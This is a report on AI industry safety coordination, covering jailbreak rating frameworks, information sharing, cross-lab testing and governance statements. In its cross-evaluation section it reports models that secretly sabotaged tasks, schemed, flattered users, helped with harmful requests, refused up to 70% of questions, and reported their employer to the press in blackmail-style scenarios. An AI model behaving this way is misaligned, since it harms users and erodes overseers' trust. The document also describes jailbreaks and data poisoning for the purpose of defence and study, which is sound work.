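In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for scoring jailbreaks that get around a model's protections against helping with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, two organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently, or spend their time on a minor weakness while a serious one goes unfixed. The announcement includes praise from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not from Meta. The framework is at version 1.0, and the Forum is taking public comments until 21 December.

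Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. An assessor gives a jailbreak between 0 and 3 points in each of four categories. The last column below shows example scores for an imaginary jailbreak.

| Category | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Example |
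|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what attackers can already do with existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the task runs automatically | 3 |
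| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2 |

The first two categories measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The example gets 2 + 1 = 3 points for severity and 3 + 2 = 5 for likelihood, for a total of 8 out of 12. The final rating runs from low to critical. Under invented bands of 1 to 3 points for low, 4 to 6 for medium, 7 to 9 for high and 10 to 12 for critical, this jailbreak would be rated high.

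Simply adding the scores would sometimes give absurd results. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, but scores 3 in every other category, would get 9 points and outrank the example. The Forum therefore treats capability gain as the most important category and uses it to limit how far the other categories can raise or lower the rating. A widely known trick that unlocks nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use, and a jailbreak that removes a model's protection entirely shouldn't count as minor just because it is hard to find.

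The framework builds on a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, after an incident that had made its Claude Fable 5 model temporarily unavailable. The draft has four categories very similar to the framework's, and five final levels. The sum of the category scores sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise the rating, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. This prevents a company from playing down a weakness in its own product, although assessors may reach different results because they are free to raise the rating.

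Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a poor way to track the total danger over the years, for the reason the Forum gave in its biosafety brief. A fall in the average score between 2026 and 2028 might only mean that attackers had acquired better tools elsewhere.

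The scores also don't account for where a model is used. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A medium-rated jailbreak could do more harm in an agent that can open a company's customer records than a high-rated one in a chatbot without that access, so a customer would need to consider the rating alongside what it knows about its own systems.

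The scope and discovery scores may not separate jailbreaks as well as the Forum hopes. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. These jailbreaks came from combining simple techniques that were already public. If most reported jailbreaks are broad and easy to find, the ranking will depend largely on capability gain, which is probably the hardest category to judge.

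### Do two assessors agree?

The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Two people who rate most jailbreaks as minor will often agree by chance, so counting how often they agree isn't enough. In an example with invented figures, assessors A and B separately rate the same 100 jailbreaks, and "urgent" means a rating of high or critical.

| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
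|---|---|---|---|
| **A: urgent** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not urgent** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 jailbreaks, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each calls 20% of the jailbreaks urgent. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "urgent" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "not urgent" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would have agreed 68% of the time.

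Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often regard 0.6 or more as good, though that is only a convention. These assessors do better than chance, since assessors labeling at random would agree on 10 or more urgent cases less than once in a thousand tries. But their agreement is too weak to rely on. They agreed on only 10 of the 30 jailbreaks that at least one of them called urgent.

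The number of jailbreaks also matters. With 20 jailbreaks in the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.375, but chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about one time in six. If the assessors use all four ratings, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between low and critical as worse than one between high and critical.

The Forum should choose assessors from different companies and, if possible, hide whose model each jailbreak affects, because a developer has a reason to rate its own weaknesses as minor. Even a high kappa would show only that the assessors read the instructions in the same way, and they could all be wrong about the danger. The Forum also intends to check whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk, presumably by, for example, having security professionals use some of the jailbreaks under controlled conditions. The scores would then be specific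 enough to act on if companies attached a duty to them, such as fixing a critical jailbreak within a set number of days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the system while it is still taking comments.

### AILuminate

The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, AI companies and academics, evaluates models rather than individual jailbreaks. It covers attacks that use text alone and attacks that combine text with images. Testers first give a system prompts from a range of hazard categories and calculate a baseline safety score. They then apply different types of attack to the prompts and score the answers again. The results form a grid of hazards and attacks, so a developer can see which attacks work for which hazards. MLCommons keeps the attack results separate from the models and the prompt collection, because a developer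 that trained a model on the test could raise its score without making the model safer.

The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap". MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack than on the ordinary test. A buyer should look at both scores, because a model that is less safe in both conditions can have a smaller gap. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 95% of ordinary prompts safely and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5.

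In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned the grade "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than a reference system, and none earned "Excellent". MLCommons removed the systems' names before publishing. This probably made developers more willing to see a trial version published, but it also means that customers can't use the results to choose a product and companies with poor scores feel no public pressure. The benchmark is specific enough for testers to repeat, but a customer or regulator would also need the names and a minimum score to act on it.

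### Setting the pace of development

None of these proposals involves a company developing its models more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, raised that possibility. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employed by companies building frontier models. There were 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei and, as Willison notes, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Leaders of companies that belong to a coordination body thus supported the statement, though no such body issued it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

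The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, through technology and governance. Automated development means AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Willison, who quotes the request, says the signatories worry about the combination of faster progress from automation and intense competition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

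Signatories and supporters could therefore back the statement while disagreeing about when or whether to slow down, which is partly why such a short text can attract over 1,000 names. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Altman was less conditional, telling reporters of a "need to pace it" as models become more capable. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement but also called for "clear, mandatory rules", which its central request doesn't mention (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

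It is hard to tell from the signatures how strongly people inside the companies feel. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and counted 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total. Only 70 people had added a public comment. Some signatories may have feared their employer's reaction, although several employers' leaders had also signed.

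Amodei's September essay goes further than the statement and sets out a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. The first part is permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised without waiting for its rivals. ETV Bharat reports that Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI. "Employee-level" is firmer than the "sufficient" access in the Partnership on AI's deployment guidance, because an evaluator can compare its permissions with those of staff. Each company should still say which employees it means, since a salesperson and a safety researcher can have very different access.

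Access alone would not slow AI development, but it could make a slowdown easier to agree on, because each company would know more about what its rivals were doing. The essay also calls for companies to coordinate, which Amodei acknowledged raises antitrust problems. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said that the direction was right and the details needed work. In July he had proposed a US-backed standards body that could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation.

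Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. In Meta's view, no public or private body should govern AI, and each company should ensure its own products are safe. This approach has some advantages. Companies that follow different methods are less likely to make the same mistake, and they can fix a known problem without waiting for a committee. Meta can also point to Muse, which it says it delayed by months.

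The signatories, some of whom work at Meta, had already given the main reply, which is that competition keeps any single company from slowing down alone. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back one product for a few months, but not that it would keep doing so while rivals took its customers. A company that makes its own model safe also can't prevent an accident with someone else's.

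Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve, and that regulation could slow innovation. Engineers can measure how much a model helps a novice, but they can't determine by measurement how much help is too much. The Forum has said that this kind of judgement needs input from the public. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

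The call for a slowdown is still far less specific than a jailbreak score. For companies to act on it, it would have to specify what they must limit, perhaps the computing power for a training run or the amount of research they hand over to AI agents. It would also have to specify who can impose the limit, on what evidence, how outsiders would detect a breach and when the limit ends. For example, it might bar training runs above a certain size for six months unless outside evaluators confirm that a developer's safeguards work. Each added detail would make compliance easier to check. If the companies agreed on the limit among themselves, each detail would also bring their agreement closer to the joint restriction of output that competition law forbids, so the most specific version would probably have to be a law.

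## Sharing warnings, tests and research money

Coordination bodies also run ongoing joint operations. Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about attacks on their models, and its founders paid into a shared fund for outside research. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. This work can improve a product within weeks, but outsiders see little of it.

### The Forum's agreement on sharing information

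In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried the idea on a small scale by helping notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

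The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and *data poisoning*, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it. A warning might describe the attacker or the method.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting on its own in dangerous ways.

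Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive from each other only for purposes related to safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including better safeguards, new evaluations and training that closes a known gap. A company could train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival reported, but presumably could not use the report to win over the rival's customers. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and mentions no duty to share information.

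The Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

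The Forum's description did not include the number of warnings, response times, or any indication of whether a member had ever refused to send a warning or act on one. It would be consistent with ten useful warnings a week or ten a year. Felstead had already noted in 2025 that few details were public.

None of the Forum's examples is clearly a capability of concern, although the Forum says that members shared the information the agreement covers. Warnings about such capabilities are probably the hardest to send. A company can fix a jailbreak before telling its rivals about it, but if it warns them about what its unreleased model can do, it also reveals how far ahead it is.

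The Forum could publish totals without helping attackers. Each year it could state how many warnings members sent in each category, how many the recipients confirmed, and how long a typical fix took. The number of confirmed fixes would be more informative than the number of warnings, since counting warnings alone would reward members for sending trivial ones, and the Forum worries about burdening recipients with "low-value noise".

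### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident response and incident reporting, which people often confuse with it. Suppose an AI agent shuts down part of a hospital's computer network. Engineers disconnect the agent and restore the network, which is *incident response*. If the developer notifies a regulator, as the law may require, that is *incident reporting*. If it tells its competitors what kind of instruction caused the shutdown, that is *information sharing*.

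| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Stopping the harm and recovering |
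| Usual basis | Choice and trust | A legal duty | The developer's own plans |

The Forum runs only the first of these among its members. It said in slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

If telling a rival about a near miss automatically triggered a duty to tell a regulator, companies would share fewer near misses. The Forum therefore wants companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and share minor ones through a separate, voluntary channel. It also warns that a regulator may not have the staff to act on the reports it receives.

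This is sensible, but the Forum's members also benefit from narrow reporting duties. A company with an embarrassing incident could call it a near miss and tell only its five fellow members. The rules should therefore make clear that sharing an event neither creates nor removes a duty to report it. The Forum also argues that deadlines should leave time for a thorough analysis. A regulator could allow for that by asking for a brief notice within days and the full analysis later.

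### One warning from discovery to repair

The example below follows an invented warning from company A to company B. The dates are invented too.

| Day | What happens | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tester at A finds a prompt that gets A's model to help someone grow a dangerous virus | The tester tells only A's own engineers |
| 1 | The tester tries the prompt on B's public model, and it works | B's terms forbid such tests, or B suspends the account |
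| 4 | A's biosecurity lead and a lawyer approve a warning | A wants to fix its own model first, or doesn't want to put its weakness in writing |
| 6 | A sends B the prompt, the answers and a filter that blocks the prompt | The message goes to someone in B's policy team who can't judge it |
| 8 | B's engineers reproduce the problem | B has updated its model, or A left out an important setting |
| 10 | B decides how urgent the problem is | B thinks A has exaggerated, or its engineers are busy with a launch |
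| 20 | B installs a filter | The filter also blocks legitimate virologists, so B weakens it |
| 21 | B tells A, and A tries the prompt again | Nobody has to reply |

B knows nothing about the attack for the first six days. A could save most of that time by sending a two-line alert on day 1. B could then start looking for the attack in its own traffic while A's lawyer reads the full warning. Companies can prevent the delay on day 6 by naming in advance who receives each kind of warning, which is close to what the Forum recommends. The Forum's new rating framework should shorten the argument on day 10 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

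The delay on day 4 has more to do with incentives. While A's model still has the flaw, a leak would hurt A, so A has a reason to wait. Once A has fixed its model, the warning mainly protects a competitor. A still gains if the warning prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry, or if B returns the favour later. But A can count on the favour only if it learns that B used the warning, so the reply on day 21 matters more than it seems to. The Forum's staff could also track which members receive warnings but never send any.

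### Sharing information about copying

Bloomberg reported on 6 April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum against adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Two days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wrote of an announcement by the three companies and of industrial espionage in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Bloomberg more carefully described copying that breaks a provider's terms of service, which is not clearly espionage when a customer has paid for the answers and then misuses them.

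Sharing information probably helps AI companies stop others from copying their models. A copier needs a very large number of answers from a model and can spread its requests over many accounts. If OpenAI blocks those accounts, the copier can go to Anthropic, which has no reason to suspect it. But if OpenAI shares the pattern of requests, Anthropic can look for it. Banks share information to catch fraudsters in a similar way.

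Preventing the copying of models can be seen as safety work because copies may lack safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor or withdraw them. The Forum's category of threats also includes unauthorised access to models, so the subject arguably fits the agreement. However, a cheap imitation of a writing assistant takes customers from the original developer without endangering anyone.

Which cases the companies pursue could show whether they are motivated more by safety or by protecting their products. If safety were the main reason, they would concentrate on requests about biology and cyberattacks, treat American and Chinese copiers alike, and care whether the copy had safeguards. If they mainly wanted to protect their products, they would pursue whoever took the most valuable answers. The companies haven't published enough to tell. They probably have both motives, with the commercial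 one stronger, because all three would have a reason to act against copying even if the copies were safe.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September it was part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which cites Bloomberg. Combining these concerns is politically useful because a legislator who cares mostly about China can vote for the exemption and also protect warnings about biological weapons.

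The Forum's members also use the channel to track copying by Chinese developers, which may limit who gets warnings. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but its members are unlikely to invite Chinese ones. A jailbreak that works on several American models might work on a Chinese model too.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

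In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a separate report (OpenAI, 2025).

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. Each company used the other's API, the service that gives outside programmers access to a model, and each switched off some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both companies were more interested in what a model tends to do under pressure than in how often it would face that pressure. To reduce the chance of misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing.

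Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in long conversations and invented difficult situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the answers, almost always without being told which model had given them. OpenAI used its standard tests, including prompts its red-teamers had written to make a model break its instructions.

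| Behaviour | Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattering or agreeing too readily | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Secretly sabotaging a task | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the test's tools better |
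| Obeying the operator over the user | OpenAI | Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
| Scheming, or deceiving people to reach a goal | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

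Neither company found a disastrous fault in the other's models. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini overall behaved at least as well as its own models in these alignment tests. Publishing a result that favourable to a competitor is a sign that Anthropic ran the exercise in good faith.

The scores are a poor basis for ranking the models, as both companies warned. Some of the tests favoured the other company's models. OpenAI's red-teamers had found their prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on them. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Other choices favoured the tester's own models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up that it had optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of the transcripts. Nobody knows how large these opposing biases were.

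The results also depended on the choice of test. In the long conversations, o3 was about as resistant to misuse as the better Claude model. Anthropic then ran a second automated auditor, which made many short attempts, 50 times on each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. This is a good argument for having a rival test a model, since the rival's staff will have built different tests.

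The exercise had little chance of affecting a release, because customers were already using all six models. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. Both companies said newer models had improved on some of the faults, but this doesn't show that the exercise caused the improvement. OpenAI wrote that most of Anthropic's findings matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI did learn something from the stranger scenarios, such as those where a model reports its employer to the press.

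OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought that common tools would make them easier, but Anthropic said such exercises took substantial effort and would remain a small part of its testing. Anthropic preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could use them. Published tests reach many more developers, but a developer can train its model to pass them, while a rival's private tests can still reveal problems it didn't expect.

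### A second testing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic later negotiated a more formal agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the contract would have been legally binding, and that each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and kept none of the data.

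Rai described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is third-hand, since it relies on a podcast's summary of the coverage. However, The Information's word "neared" fits an abandoned deal better than ongoing talks.

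Ehsan suggests two obstacles. One is that a tester who can question a model freely can also collect its answers to train a copy, so companies have to worry about distillation by each other as well as by Chinese competitors. The other is liability. If a rival warns a company about a fault and the company releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". This liability may deter companies from accepting tests, but it could also make the tests work, because a company would find it hard to ignore a written warning.

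The ban on keeping data may have been meant to address the first obstacle, but a tester who must delete the transcripts can't easily check later whether the other company fixed the fault. An agreement could instead let an independent laboratory keep them. Like the 2025 exercise, the reported terms covered only models already on sale. To influence a release, the companies would have to give each other access to unreleased models, which would make both obstacles harder to overcome.

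### The cryptography statement of December 2026

*Coordinated disclosure* is a long-established practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it, and publishes the details only after they have had time to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic applied a version of this practice to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

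Because the flaw is in the mathematics, a patch from one software company can't fix it, and everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. They can switch to NIST's post-quantum standards, existing encryption methods that are meant to withstand future quantum computers and aren't affected by the weaknesses. The two companies had planned to take several years to switch but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

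The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called such discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both can be right if nobody else has found the weaknesses yet. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could well do the same, which is a strong argument for switching quickly.

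Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it publicly described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic thus seems to publish findings that put nobody at risk, but to withhold them when many people are exposed.

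Acting together probably made it easier for the companies to hold back. Researchers normally get credit by publishing first, so each company had a reason to publish before the other. A joint statement gives both credit at once, and keeping the dates private avoids a public argument over who was first. Without the dates, outsiders also can't work out how long the companies waited before telling the government.

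In the Forum's terms, this was information sharing with a government, since the companies reported no attack. A model's ability to find flaws in widely used encryption seems to be a capability of concern, but in their statement the companies don't mention the Forum or say whether Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft got an early warning.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that they were continuing. The companies were willing to keep the results secret, which does them little harm, but apparently not to stop work that their competitors might continue.

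### The AI Safety Fund

The $12 million AI Safety Fund pays for research outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum describes two rounds of grants in its annual report.

| | First round | Second round (November 2025) |
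|---|---|---|
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, synthetic content |

Grants of this size can pay for a small team for a year or two, and some have produced tools that every developer can use. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 expert-checked questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with photographs from laboratory work. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test, but like other benchmarks, it doesn't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice. Another grant paid for the company Nemesys Insights to produce a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum wrote its report, Nemesys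 had not released the set because reviewers were still checking whether it could help an attacker.

A shared fund suits this kind of work because every developer needs a good virology test, but none gains an advantage from paying for one that its rivals can also use. A test from an outside team is also more believable than one a company wrote for its own model.

However, the fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced its closure. The Forum then took over, and all six of its directors work for AI developers. The Forum doesn't explain in its annual report how it now chooses projects. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Those may well be useful, but a researcher who wants to examine whether the members keep their promises would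 now have to ask the members' own association for the money. A selection panel from outside the companies and a guarantee that grantees can publish without approval would reduce this problem.

The fund is tiny compared with what the AI industry spends. If Meta, which is not one of the donors, invests the full $145 billion it has mentioned for 2026, it will spend the equivalent of the fund's $12 million about every 45 minutes. Most of Meta's spending would go to data centres and chips, so a comparison with the donors' own spending on safety research would be fairer, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for that. The two rounds had used at least $9.2 million by the end of 2025. Unless the donors give more, that leaves at most $2.8 million, which is less than the second round alone used.

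## How member organisations adopt a proposal

Only the members of a coordination body can carry out the proposals it publishes. *Adoption* covers anything a member does to take up a proposal, from sending an employee to a drafting meeting to letting outsiders inspect the company's systems. Journalists tend to write that companies "agreed" to a text in all of these cases, so readers have to find out what each company did.

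### Six degrees of adoption

The table lists the degrees from weakest to strongest. Companies differ in who decides what, so the third column shows only a typical pattern.

| Degree | What the company does | Who has to agree | Why a proposal may stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Sends staff to help with the text | A research or policy manager | The company can already say it helped |
| Endorsing | Praises the text in public | The heads of policy and communications | Praise brings good publicity and creates no work |
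| Signing | Puts its name to stated promises | The chief executive, after the lawyers | A plaintiff or regulator could quote the promise later |
| Writing it into policy | Changes its own rules | Safety, legal and product managers, sometimes the board | The text is too vague to turn into a rule |
| Giving it staff and a deadline | Names a person in charge, a budget and a date | Whoever controls the budget, and the managers whose engineers do the work | The same engineers are needed for a launch |
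| Accepting outside examination | Lets an outsider check the result | The chief executive, the security team, the lawyers and the board | Fear of leaks, lawsuits or a bad result |

Suppose a working group proposes that members repair any jailbreak rated "critical" within 14 days. A company's security researcher helps write the proposal, and the company's head of policy praises it on the day it comes out. The chief executive signs it after a lawyer changes "repair" to "make reasonable efforts to address". Someone then has to write a company rule that names the team responsible and the person who can grant extensions. The team needs engineers on call at weekends, and another manager has to accept that a product may be late as a result. An auditor would need the log of reported jailbreaks and the repair dates. If the company stops after the signature, its chief executive may believe it has adopted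 the proposal even though the engineers have never heard of it.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, describes the later steps in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The framework required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers the filters had blocked by mistake and decided who deserved an exemption. Partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and views of what was dangerous.

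Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like its framework, which made the goal official and gave one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of following decisions across departments. This is an insider's judgement, since there is no similar company without a framework to compare. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort, and reports that the framework worked less well for information security. A vague clause evidently causes trouble inside a company as well as for regulators. Some employees thought the security standard meant that even a skilled colleague with authorised access must be unable to steal a model's weights, while others thought it required much less.

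Anthropic publishes the approvals it requires. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions to develop or release a model, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint some of the directors. A working group's proposal therefore has to go from the employee who helped draft it to the two executives and then to the board. The Frontier Model Forum's directors, most of whom work in policy, can start this process but can't approve the proposal on Anthropic's behalf.

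How fully a company adopts a proposal is separate from how strict the proposal is. A company can sign a promise that changes nothing it does, or set itself a strict rule without any joint text. It also does not have to go through the degrees of adoption in order. For example, Anthropic offered outside evaluators employee-level access before any coordination body had asked for it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

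King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to ask whether they could support common principles. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions among companies, officials and academics. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, when the King received guests from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace.

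The companies helped to draft the principles. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies showed their support through this help and by attending the reception. None had formally signed the principles, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), although LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that leading technology firms had "agreed" them. Freedom Bunker also reports that the principles include no enforcement or duty to report.

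That evidence shows only the first degree of adoption, taking part. Some companies went slightly further. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments abroad, said that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", in a statement carried by IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the principles an important initiative. However, The National notes that he gave up running Google's AI work in August, so he no longer manages the products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in September, argued that each company is responsible for its own safe deployment, and did not return in December.

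Most of the principles would be hard to write into a company's rules. An engineer couldn't tell from "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" what to do differently. One more definite principle is that people must make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and that their approval must be more than a formality. A company could check its contracts with armies, courts and hospitals against that. Another principle is that developers and the organisations that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Lawyers would probably want to discuss that at length before a company signed.

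The Ditchley Foundation says it did not set out to design a regulatory system, so the lack of penalties isn't a failure by its own standard. The principles may matter more as a draft for governments. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If Burnham's officials borrow from the principles, the companies will have helped write a binding agreement without signing it themselves.

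### Case studies of synthetic media

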